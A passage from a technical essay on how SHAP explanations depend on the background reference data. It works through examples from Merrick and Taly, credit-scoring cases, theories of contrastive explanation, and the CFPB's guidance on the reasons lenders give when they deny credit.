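The 100-row limit in SHAP's standard masker for tables probably caused the change. SHAP's documentation for TreeExplainer doesn't mention the limit, and people working with the package have disagreed about whether it applies to that explainer. CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, proposed warning users whose background exceeds the limit. In the GitHub discussion, the user rozeni89 quoted code in which TreeExplainer passes its background to the masker and gets a reduced one back. The background shrank to 100 rows whatever this user tried. CloseChoice, one of the package's developers, replied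 that TreeExplainer should not subsample anything and asked for an example that reproduced the problem.

The output on the documentation page supports rozeni89 because it matches what the quoted code would produce. The limit therefore evidently applied to TreeExplainer in the version that generated the page. In this example, the limit changes the boy's sex score from about −0.125 to −0.145.

Running the explanation again is unlikely to reveal that SHAP used only some of the rows supplied. Its sampling function uses a fixed random seed by default, so it picks the same 100 rows and produces the same scores each time. A better check is to average the model's predictions over all the rows supplied and compare the result with the base value. If they differ by more than rounding error, SHAP has probably left some rows out.

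### The same comparisons with different weights

Several explanation methods differ only in how they weight the single-reference comparisons. Merrick and Taly demonstrate this with a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and the other 10% are women who don't. The input being explained is a man who lifts well, and the model's prediction for him is 1.

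A man who lifts well gets scores for being male and for lifting well of (½, ½) against a woman who lifts badly, (1, 0) against a woman who lifts well, (0, 1) against a man who lifts badly, and (0, 0) against a man like himself. Kernel SHAP weights these comparisons by how common each type is among the actual applicants. QII, another method based on Shapley values, draws each absent feature separately, so its references include some women who lift well. In Merrick and Taly's interpretation, IME, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, gives all four types equal weight.

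| Method | Women, lift badly | Women, lift well | Men, lift badly | Men, lift well | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 10% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats the two features identically, but Kernel SHAP gives lifting nine times the score of being male. Nine out of ten references are men, and being male gets no credit in a comparison with another man. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination might dismiss a score of 0.05, even though the model never recommends a woman.

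Equal weights restore the symmetry here, but they give a quarter of the weight to women who lift well, a type of applicant the company has never had.

### Opposite scores can cancel

Suppose the bank compares its applicant, who owes 8, with one person who owes 2 and another who owes 14. Under the original model, debt gets a score of −9 in the first comparison and +9 in the second. Its SHAP score is the average of the two, which is zero, even though debt makes a difference of 9 points in each comparison.

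A feature that the model ignores also has a SHAP score of zero. Merrick and Taly prove this from Proposition 1. Replacing such a feature never changes a prediction, so it scores zero against every reference, and the average is therefore zero. But a SHAP score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because large positive scores against some references can cancel large negative scores against others.

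Merrick and Taly found a case of this in the Bike Sharing dataset, which records hourly bicycle rentals. They trained a tree-based model on data from 2011, using the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it was a working day. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012. The average prediction over the reference distribution was 151. Temperature had a SHAP score of 47 and the hour only 3. Yet the hour had the largest absolute score of the five features in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons.

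To see what the average concealed, they used k-means clustering to sort the references into five groups with similar scores.

| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |
| All | 151 | +3 | +47 |

The group with an average of 28 rentals presumably consists mostly of late-night hours, which are much less busy than 9 p.m. The group with an average of 375 is probably mostly rush hours, which are busier than 9 p.m. Temperature raises the prediction relative to all five groups, so its scores add up, while the hour's positive and negative scores cancel. Ignoring signs, the group scores for the hour have a weighted average of about 95 rentals, twice the 47 for temperature.

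The SHAP score of 3 is still a correct average. It means that, for this model, the effect of 9 p.m. is close to the average effect of the hours in the background. It would be wrong to conclude that the model barely used the hour, or that the prediction would have been much the same at 3 a.m.

An average can also dilute a strong effect that appears in only a few comparisons. Merrick and Taly's second dataset, Adult Income, records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They explained a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person with no capital gains. Capital gains had a SHAP score of −0.03, on a scale where predictions run from 0 to 1. Nearly all of that score came from one group containing 4.4% of the references. When the person was compared with that group alone, the feature scored −0.70. The model's average prediction for the group was 0.99. More than 90% of people in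 the dataset also have no capital gains, and comparing the person with them gives the feature a score of zero.

Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the single-reference scores and checking their spread, for example with the variance and interquartile range, before relying on the average. Clustering gives more detail, but the number of groups is a matter of judgment, and they describe their choice of five as arbitrary. One group would just reproduce the SHAP scores, and one group per reference would give thousands of separate explanations. The method groups references by their scores, so someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common. For the bicycle model, grouping the references by hour of the day might be easier to understand.

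SHAP's software returns only the averages. A user who wants the score from each comparison can run it once per background row, with that row as the entire background. For an exact calculation, these runs together take about as many model predictions as a single run with all the rows, because each composite input takes its absent values from one row in either case.

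## Why the scores explain a difference and not the prediction itself

SHAP scores account for the gap between a prediction and the base value, and they leave the base value itself unexplained. By the efficiency axiom, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the background dataset:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − (1/N) Σⱼ f(r⁽ʲ⁾)

The scores add up to f(x) minus the base value, which is the model's average prediction over the background rows, so changing those rows usually changes the total. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests explanation methods on a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, defines local accuracy this way. People more often write f(x) as the base value plus the scores, which makes it look as though the features account for all of f(x). Lundberg and Lee (2017) more carefully described the scores as explaining how to get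 from the base value to the model's output.

### One prediction and two backgrounds

Take the model f = 3a + 2b and a case with a = 4 and b = 1, for which f = 14. As with the bank's model, each feature's score is its coefficient, w, times the difference between its value and the background mean:

φ = w(x − mean)

Kumar and colleagues derive this formula for independent features, where marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Marginal SHAP gives the same result for a linear model even if the features are correlated.

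| Background means of a and b | Base value | Score for a | Score for b | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 3 × (4 − 2) = 6 | 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 | 2 |
| 5 and 0 | 15 | 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | −1 |

Both scores change sign, although the model, the case and the prediction of 14 stay the same. The case has more of a and less of b than the first background, but less of a and more of b than the second.

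A reader can't tell from the scores alone how large the prediction is. If the developers added 1,000 to the model's output for every case, the prediction would rise to 1,014 and the first base value to 1,012, but the scores would still be 6 and −4.

For linear models, Lundberg and Lee use the constant term as the starting point. This is correct only if the features are centred by subtracting the background mean from each one. With a′ = a − 2 and b′ = b − 3, the same model becomes 12 + 3a′ + 2b′, and its constant is the base value. Centring the features on the second background instead would make the constant 15.

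Setting the empty coalition's value to zero and leaving the other values unchanged makes the scores add up to the prediction, 14. Whichever feature joins first then receives the whole base value, so on average each of the two features gets half of it. The scores become 12 and 2 with the first background, and 4.5 and 9.5 with the second, so they still depend on the background. This rule would also give a share of the base value to any feature that the model ignores.

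### Reading zeros and signs

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) presents an invented loan explanation as an itemized receipt. The receipt starts at a 50% chance of acceptance. Income adds 10 percentage points, age subtracts 15, the number of children adds 22 and home ownership status subtracts 30, which leaves 37% and a denial. The paper explains that what helped about the number of children depends on the background data. The applicant may have more children than the people in the background or fewer. Without knowing who those people are, the applicant can't tell which, and the 30 points lost on home ownership are just as hard to interpret.

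A positive score means that, on average over the comparisons, the explained input's value raises the prediction relative to the background values. A higher value wouldn't necessarily raise it further. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature gets a score of +2. This person might notice that 1 is above average and try to increase x, but the prediction is already at its maximum and would fall to 1 at x = 2.

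Readers can make the opposite mistake with negative scores. In the linear example, every unit of a adds 3 to the prediction, yet a scores −3 with the second background, only because the cases in that background have more of a. Whether a negative score is bad news also depends on what the model predicts. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) discusses a feature with a negative score in a model that predicts rejection. The feature's current value helps the applicant, compared with the training set.

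A feature that the model uses can still score zero, which happens in a linear model when the feature's value equals its background mean. The ranking of the features depends on the background, as their signs do. With background means of 3.5 and −1, a scores 1.5 and b scores 4, so b ranks above a, even though b has the smaller coefficient and contributes only 2 of the 14.

### What stays the same when the background changes

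In an additive model, the difference between two people's scores doesn't depend on the background, provided that both explanations use the same one. Such a model has the form f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_M(x_M), where each g can be a curve or a set of steps. Feature i's score is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background. When we subtract one person's score from another's, the average cancels:

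φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(y) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(yᵢ)

Suppose a second case has a = 1 and b = 2, so its prediction is 7.

| | Score for a, means 2 and 3 | Score for b, means 2 and 3 | Score for a, means 5 and 0 | Score for b, means 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, prediction 14 | 6 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Second case, prediction 7 | −3 | −2 | −12 | 4 |
| Difference | 9 | −2 | 9 | −2 |

Switching backgrounds lowers every case's score for a by 9 and raises every case's score for b by 6. In a plot of one feature's scores, all the points would therefore move by the same amount and keep their order.

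The differences of 9 and −2 are also the scores the first case gets if the second case is its only reference. So the part of the explanation that stays the same when the background changes is also a comparison, between the two cases.

With interactions, even this part can change. In the Titanic example, everyone who is young or female survives. The boy, who survives, and an adult man, who doesn't, get these scores:

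| | Age, against girls | Sex, against girls | Age, against adult men | Sex, against adult men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adult man | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The man's scores against a girl are averages over the two orders in which his age and sex can replace hers. If we change the age first, the girl becomes a woman, who is still predicted to survive, and changing the sex then takes the prediction from 1 to 0. If we change the sex first, the girl becomes a boy, who is also predicted to survive, and changing the age then causes the whole drop. Each feature therefore gets −0.5.

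The two passengers are both male, yet their scores for sex differ by half a point when girls are the reference. That difference can't be the part of the boy's advantage due to sex, because the two don't differ in sex. Comparing them directly attributes the full point to age. When a model has interactions, it is safer to compare two people by using one as the reference for the other than by subtracting their published scores.

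Under marginal SHAP, the difference between two cases' total scores always equals the difference between their predictions, whatever the model. That difference is 1 in both halves of the table. A feature that a model ignores also scores zero with every background.

### Whether an all-zero background gives absolute scores

Geada and colleagues explain the prediction of a model that adds up its four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. They do this once with a single background row of zeros, and once with 100 background rows of random numbers between 0 and 10.

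| Background | Base value | First input | Second input | Third input | Fourth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of zeros | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 random rows | 20.36 | −3.85 | −3.23 | −2.34 | −0.93 |

In both sets, the base value plus the scores equals the prediction of 10, apart from rounding. The linear formula shows where the second set comes from. The first input is 1 and its score is −3.85, so its average in the random rows must have been 4.85. The other three averages were 5.23, 5.34 and 4.93, all near the expected 5.

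Geada and colleagues find the second set less intuitive and say that it poorly reflects how the model works. They consider it a disadvantage that SHAP's scores compare a prediction with background data and not with "true" exclusion of a feature. The zeros do reproduce true exclusion in this model, but Geada and colleagues warn that choosing them took inside knowledge of the model, which people usually lack.

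The scores are still comparisons when the background is all zeros. The zeros describe a case with a prediction of 0, and each score is the input's value minus 0. Subtracting 0 doesn't change the value, so the reference is easy to overlook.

A feature's score depends on the background, as a change of units shows. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, and the temperature is 20 °C. Against a background of zero, temperature scores 20. If an engineer rewrites the model to take Fahrenheit and give the same predictions, the temperature becomes 68 °F and its score against zero becomes 37.8, because 0 °F is colder than 0 °C. If the background were an actual day at 10 °C (50 °F), the score would be 10 in both versions.

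Zero is easier to justify as a background value when it stands for a real absence, such as owing no money. For the bank's applicant, a row of zeros gives a base value of 40 and scores of +36 for income, −12 for debt and +8 for years in the job. These scores compare the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in a job, although they look absolute because they match the terms of the bank's formula. Since nobody can owe less than nothing, debt could never get a positive score against this background, even for an applicant who owes far less than most.

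The same issue arises in physics, where *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, neural networks that learn to solve physical equations. Setting a region of the input to zero compares that region with its absence. Setting it to the sample's mean preserves the total mass, which may be more physically sensible. For one sample of fluid flowing through a porous material, the two baselines produced very different maps of importance. The explanations were about equally faithful in tests, but each baseline had its own reference scores, so the tests could not show which baseline was right. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the scores, because scores from different baselines answer different questions.

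*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, concludes that every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. It lists all zeros as one common choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tables of data rarely contain a neutral reference point.

*VARSHAP* (2025) treats SHAP's dependence on a background dataset as a defect, because the scores may reflect average effects and hide how the model behaves near a particular case. This could mislead a doctor whose patient belongs to an unusual subgroup. *VARSHAP* proposes a local measure based on variance instead. Such a measure is useful for describing how the model behaves near one patient, but it doesn't explain why that patient's prediction differs from other patients' predictions. It also requires someone to decide which cases count as near, a decision that Sarpong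 and Commey include among the assumptions behind such methods.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Psychologists and philosophers studied explanations of differences, called contrastive explanations, long before SHAP. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this rather than that?", where "that" is called the foil. Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people who ask why an event happened are usually surprised by it, and that they want to know what accounts for the difference between the event and a more normal alternative.

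One of their examples, taken from a book on causation in law, is a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. They agree about the facts but are answering different questions, because the wife is comparing today with other days, when he had the ulcer but no indigestion, and the doctor is comparing him with other people.

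SHAP's scores depend on the reference used for comparison. Suppose a model outputs 1, predicting indigestion, only for someone who has an ulcer and has eaten parsnips, and we want to explain its prediction for a man who meets both conditions. If the reference is the same man on a day without parsnips, the parsnips score 1 and the ulcer scores 0. If the reference is a healthy person who has also eaten parsnips, the ulcer scores 1 and the parsnips score 0. If the reference is a healthy person who hasn't eaten parsnips, each scores ½.

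Kahneman and Miller also describe an experiment on why people chose nursing as a profession. Student nurses tended to mention its attractions, while graduate nurses were more likely to mention their own qualities, such as liking people. The difference disappeared when the question included a foil. When asked why they chose nursing rather than another profession, most people in both groups talked about nursing. When asked why they chose it when most of their friends did not, they talked mainly about themselves. The two groups had apparently assumed different foils when the question didn't include one. Two analysts who explain the same prediction with different backgrounds can seem to disagree in the same way.

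Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The explanation is whatever distinguishes the event from the alternative it is compared with, called the foil. One of Hilton's examples is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 instead of continuing a conventional war. The state of war between the two countries doesn't explain the choice, because it is common to both alternatives. SHAP has an exact counterpart to this rule, since a feature scores zero against any reference that has the same value for it.

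A foil can be another real case, as SHAP's references are. The philosopher Lipton asks in *Making a Difference* why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis. Both men could have developed it, so explaining Smith's illness doesn't by itself explain why Jones stayed well. A good answer names a cause in Smith's case that had no counterpart in Jones's, so untreated syphilis explains the difference only if Jones didn't have it too.

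Lipton also explains that people name a particular foil, instead of asking "Why this rather than not this?", because there are too many ways for something not to happen. A runner who won might have lost to any of the others, for any number of reasons, and naming one rival determines which reasons matter. Asking why the bank's applicant got 72 rather than some other score is just as open-ended. A background dataset makes the question specific enough to have a numerical answer.

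Lipton leaves open how to explain an event when it differs from the foil in several ways, some of which work against each other, as is nearly always the case with two loan applicants. Shapley values are one way to handle this for models. They average each difference's effect over every order in which the differences can be introduced. Lipton's account identifies the problem but doesn't require this solution.

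Not everyone agrees that all explanations are contrastive. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of over 250 social science publications, lists contrast as its first major finding. But it also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind, and want to know the chain of causes that led to it. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) largely assumes that people who request explanations of algorithmic predictions have a contrasting outcome in mind. This is plausible for a rejected applicant but less so for an engineer who wants to trace how a model arrived at 72, though SHAP scores would not give that engineer a chain of causes anyway.

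### Whether an average can be a foil

Kumar and colleagues consider treating SHAP's base value as the foil, so that the scores explain why the prediction is f(x) rather than the average prediction. They object that there may be no case with the average prediction. For example, the Titanic model's base value is about 0.75 with all passengers as the background, but the model predicts almost exactly 0 or 1 for every passenger, so it would be strange for anyone to have expected a prediction of 0.75.

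The reply is that each reference is a foil. Merrick and Taly proved that marginal SHAP scores are averages of single-reference comparisons, each of which explains why the model predicts f(x) rather than f(r), where r is a row in the background dataset. The boy's scores average his comparisons with men, women, boys and girls, all of whom can exist. The base value is only the average of the foils' predictions, so it doesn't need to be anyone's prediction. This reply doesn't cover conditional SHAP, because its scores aren't based on a fixed set of references.

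Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this second reading, but they doubt that it makes sense to average many contrasts, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others. Norm theory gives the averaging some support. Kahneman and Miller think that a norm combines several cases that come to mind together, so people do compare events with mixtures. But they suggest that perhaps half a dozen cases or fewer come to mind at once, and that the event brings them to mind because they resemble it in important respects. A hundred random rows from a training set are many more cases, and they aren't chosen for their resemblance to the input being explained.

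### Everyday explanations are shorter

According to Miller, people usually select one or two causes from a great many and seldom expect a complete list. SHAP gives every feature a score, however small. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the credit this way conflicts with how people explain things. They use an example of Lipton's from Miller's review, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature because it is necessary, while either mutation can substitute for the other.

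The conflict depends on which beetle we explain. We compare it with a reference beetle that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature. If the long-winged beetle has both mutations, temperature scores ⅔ and each mutation ⅙, so SHAP also puts temperature first. If it has only one, temperature and that mutation score ½ each. The other mutation scores zero because neither beetle has it. The preference for necessary causes also depends on the fact that the beetle could have had that mutation instead, while SHAP uses only the values in the two cases.

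A closer foil makes the explanation shorter without any extra rule for selecting causes. Lipton, as Miller quotes him, requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Suppose the bank compares its applicant with someone who has the same income and four years in the job but owes 2 instead of 8. That person scores 81. Debt gets −9 and the other two features get zero, so the whole explanation is that the applicant owes more. A random background row usually differs from the applicant in every feature, and then every feature gets a nonzero score.

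SHAP scores do resemble people's explanations in one way, because both give little weight to whatever is normal. Kahneman and Miller observe that people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female, but hardly ever by saying that he is a middle-aged man, because they treat middle-aged men as the default. Similarly, being male scored so little in Merrick and Taly's moving-company example because most of the references were men.

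## Choosing which people or cases to compare with

The background dataset represents the population that a case is compared with, so whoever chooses it decides which question the SHAP scores answer. The bank could compare its applicant with everyone who applied, the people it accepted, people of the same age, or last year's applicants. Each group gives correct scores, but some of these comparisons may be irrelevant to what people want to know.

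### From a question to a set of rows

Merrick and Taly propose three steps, which they call formulate, approximate and explain. The analyst first formulates a contrastive question that names the reference population, then approximates the answer by drawing rows from that population and calculating the scores against each row. To explain the result, the analyst summarizes these scores with an average, a few typical comparisons or a breakdown by group. People who use SHAP often skip the first step and pass in whatever data they have.

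In Merrick and Taly's example, software gives a student's essay a B+. The student probably wants to know what kept it from an A−, the next grade up, so the references should be the essays that got an A−. Using all the essays as the background would compare the student's essay with many much weaker ones. Clear paragraphs might then get a high SHAP score, even though nearly all the A− essays have them too.

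### References with one outcome

Merrick and Taly applied their steps to data from Lending Club, an American online lender. Their model uses five features to predict the chance that a borrower will default. They explained its prediction for a borrower with a high income, whose predicted risk of 0.28 was too high to pass their cutoff. A positive score counts against the borrower, because it means the feature raised the predicted risk.

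| References | Base value | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

When the borrower is compared with all applicants, their credit score, income and debts appear to have played no part in the rejection. When the comparison is with accepted applicants, these three features add 0.07, about 30% of the gap. The number of recently opened accounts is the main reason in both rows, so changing the reference group affected only the lesser reasons.

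The zeros arise because most of the applicants in the full background also failed the cutoff. Merrick and Taly give the accepted share as 15% in one place and 20% in another, and either figure implies that the rejected applicants' average risk is about 0.16. The scores against all applicants are a weighted average of the scores against accepted and rejected ones. The debt ratio scores 0.03 against accepted applicants and zero overall, so it must score roughly −0.01 against rejected ones, though rounding in the figures limits the precision of this estimate.

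The appropriate outcome group depends on who is asking. *Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains a model's prediction for a customer who defaulted on a loan, although the model had put the risk near the median. Monthly income had the largest score when the customer was compared with all customers or with those who repaid. When the customer was compared with other defaulters, the number of payments over 90 days late and the share of available credit in use mattered more than income. Credit use raised the predicted risk relative to customers who repaid but lowered it relative to other defaulters.

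Woźnica and colleagues recommend comparing this customer with defaulters, because the bank wants to know why the model didn't predict a higher risk. A rejected applicant would usually learn more from a comparison with people who repaid or were accepted.

An outcome group can still be too broad. Accepted applicants include people far above the cutoff, and the features that separate an applicant near the cutoff from these very safe borrowers may not be the ones that decided the application.

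### All the training cases

When the background is the whole training set, the scores explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction for those cases. This suits a developer or auditor examining the model itself, and Woźnica and colleagues recommend it for audits. According to *RelShap* (2026), choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference if their distributions are similar. The scores can mislead when the background differs substantially from the training data.

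The training set may be a poor guide to applicants in general, though, because developers often choose its mix of cases for convenience. Woźnica and colleagues show how much the mix matters with a simple credit model:

score = 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings

The paper's printed figures seem to have wages and savings swapped. As printed, the customer's wages are below the average for both defaulters and payers, so wages could not get the positive score the paper reports. Swapping the labels produces the reported results. Defaulters then have average wages of 25 and average savings of 40, payers average 75 and 60, and the customer has 40 and 35.

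| Background | Score for wages | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters only | +25.0 | −3.3 |
| 80% defaulters, 20% payers | +8.3 | −6.0 |
| Half defaulters, half payers | −16.7 | −10.0 |
| Payers only | −58.3 | −16.7 |

Wages count in the customer's favor only if more than 70% of the background rows are defaulters. An analyst who added defaulters to the training data, to give the model more examples of them, could therefore make the customer's biggest weakness look like a strength.

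Real credit datasets can have unusual mixes too. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) use a public set of 10,000 home-equity credit records from the scoring company FICO, half of them with bad outcomes. They point out that this proportion comes from the sampling and doesn't describe a lender's actual portfolio.

A lender's own records have the opposite problem, because the lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier approval policy accepted 69% of applicants. Those accepted had a default rate of 3.3%, compared with 8.7% for everyone who applied. A model trained on the accepted group is therefore trained on safer borrowers than the people who will apply next. If that training set is also the background dataset, SHAP would compare each new applicant with past customers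 instead of all past applicants.

### Subgroups

A background drawn from a subgroup shows how a case differs from others in that subgroup. A doctor who asks why a 75-year-old patient has a high predicted risk may learn little from a comparison with 30-year-olds, because age will probably account for most of the difference in risk. If the background contains only other 75-year-olds, age scores zero and the other features account for the difference.

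Woźnica and colleagues explain a model's valuation of the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin, whose reflexes are rated 82 in data from a football video game. When he is compared with all players, his reflexes have the largest positive score, but mostly because outfield players have poor goalkeeping reflexes. The score is smaller when he is compared only with goalkeepers, and negative when he is compared only with the most valuable goalkeepers. Someone who wants to know why Lodygin isn't worth more needs the last comparison.

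Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice to users of SageMaker Clarify, its tool for explaining models. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* suggests comparing a rejected college applicant with applicants from similar demographic backgrounds. Users can also set the reference's demographic attributes, and any others the applicant cannot change, to the applicant's own values.

This helps an applicant who wants to know what to work on, but it can hide discrimination. Suppose the moving company whose model recommends only men who lift well rejects a woman who lifts well. If all the references are women, the model gives them all a zero, so both features score zero. If the reference is a man who lifts equally well, being female scores −1, which is the whole difference between rejection and recommendation. An auditor checking for discrimination needs references who differ from the applicant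 in the protected trait.

### A past period

Using rows from an earlier period as the background can help explain why predictions have changed. If the bank's average score has fallen since last year, it can use last year's applicants as the background, explain this year's predictions and average the SHAP scores for each feature. For the bank's additive model, these averages divide the fall exactly among changes in income, debt and time in the job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, tells lenders to review their scoring systems periodically and suggests, as one method, comparing recent applicants with the population used to validate the system.

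Old background rows mislead readers who assume they are current. Suppose applicants' average income has risen from 50 to 65 since the bank set up its explanations. An applicant with an income of 60 gets +6 for income against the old rows and −3 against the new ones. The bank's software will keep reporting +6 until someone replaces the background.

### Uniform draws over possible values

Some methods draw references evenly across each feature's range, so rare values count as much as common ones. The scores then show how the input compares with the whole range of possible inputs. This can help a developer test a model across that range, but it is usually a poor way to explain a person's result.

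Merrick and Taly show why, using the example of the well-educated person in the Adult Income data who has a low prediction and, like most people in the data, no capital gains. The table gives the scores for uniform draws, for the actual data, and for the five groups they found by clustering the comparisons with the actual data.

| References | Base value | Capital gains | Marital status | Relationship | Education | Age |
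|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Actual data | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 55.3% of the data | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.47 | 0.03 |

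Capital gains drawn uniformly from their range are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference case has a gain. The base value is therefore 0.82, although the model's average prediction for real people is 0.24. This person's lack of capital gains gets a score of −0.79, even though few real people have any.

More than half of the data consists of people whose predictions are about as low as this person's, and comparisons with them explain almost nothing. Two of the other groups have the same average prediction, 0.67, but give different explanations. Marital status has the largest score when this person is compared with the group that makes up 10.2% of the data, while education has the largest score when the comparison is with the group that makes up 2.1%. This person is well educated, so the people in the 2.1% group presumably have even more education.

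Someone also has to decide where each range ends. If the bank draws incomes evenly from 0 to 200, the average reference income is 100 and its applicant's income scores −24. If the range extends to 1,000 because the records include one millionaire, the score becomes −264.

### Reasons for denying credit in the United States

US credit law is a rare case where official guidance describes the comparison group. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant its specific reasons or explain the right to ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this rule, describes how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose those reasons.

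Comment 9(b)(2)-5 gives two methods. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender can calculate these averages while developing the system or while using it. Any other method is also acceptable if it gives substantially similar results to either of these.

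For an additive scoring system, both methods amount to picking the features with the lowest SHAP scores, because each SHAP score is then the feature's points minus their average over the background. The methods differ only in which background they use. Suppose the bank's passing score is 75, so its applicant with a score of 72 just misses.

| References | Average income, debt and years in the job | Average score | Income | Debt | Years |
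|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 50, 3 and 5 | 75.5 | +6 | −7.5 | −2 |
| All applicants | 80, 6 and 5 | 89 | −12 | −3 | −2 |

If the bank compares the applicant with those who just passed, debt is the main reason and income isn't a reason at all. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, income becomes the main reason. The comment allows the bank to give either answer.

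The applicant may be unable to tell which comparison the bank made. Under the same comments, a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may list "length of residence" in a notice without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026 but left this comment unchanged. Its rule of 22 April removed liability for practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programs for particular groups. The amendments cover neither section 1002.9, on notices, nor the comments on it. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes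 the other rule, of 1 May, which concerns the data that lenders report about small-business loans. It removed denial reasons from those data, which are separate from the notices that applicants receive.

The comment assumes that each factor has its own score, which isn't true of a model with interactions. For such models, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, propose a comparison with a single accepted reference in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They describe several ways to choose this reference. A common practice is to give it the best or nearly the best value for every feature, but they think percentiles such as the median are more reasonable.

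Comparing an applicant with the best values can go wrong, as it does with the bank's model. Compared with an imaginary applicant with an income of 200, no debt and 40 years in the job, the bank's applicant gets −84 for income, −12 for debt and −72 for years. Debt drops to last place, mainly because the applicant is so far from the top of the ranges for income and years.

Nair and colleagues also consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, a kind of counterfactual, as the reference. This shows applicants the smallest change that would have got them approved. But each applicant then has a different reference, which a lender may find hard to explain to its customers. The researchers' method works with any reference, and they don't settle on one.

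Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice matters, using simulated credit records and a model that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each declined applicant with 50 others who had passed narrowly, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them most like the declined applicant. The main reason for the decline differed between the two methods for 32% of the declined applicants. The model's errors had less effect, since replacing the model with the true risk formula changed the main reason for only about 7%.

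In one case, picked because the change was so large, the applicant had missed payments and was using 53% of available credit. The scores are in log odds, and a positive score means that the feature raised the estimated risk.

| References | Missed payments | Credit use | References with missed payments | Their average credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random near-passing applicants | +1.87 | −0.07 | 54% | 53% |
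| Most similar near-passing applicants | +0.61 | +1.14 | 100% | 27% |

The 32% figure comes from simulated data, so it may not hold for any real lender. But it shows that "applicants who just passed" is still too vague to determine the reasons. Drawing these applicants at random is closer to the wording of comment 9(b)(2)-5, which refers to the average of such applicants in general. A lender that used only the most similar applicants would have to argue that its results were substantially similar, which is hard if a third of the main reasons change. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the regulation doesn't specifically address the type of Shapley calculation they used.

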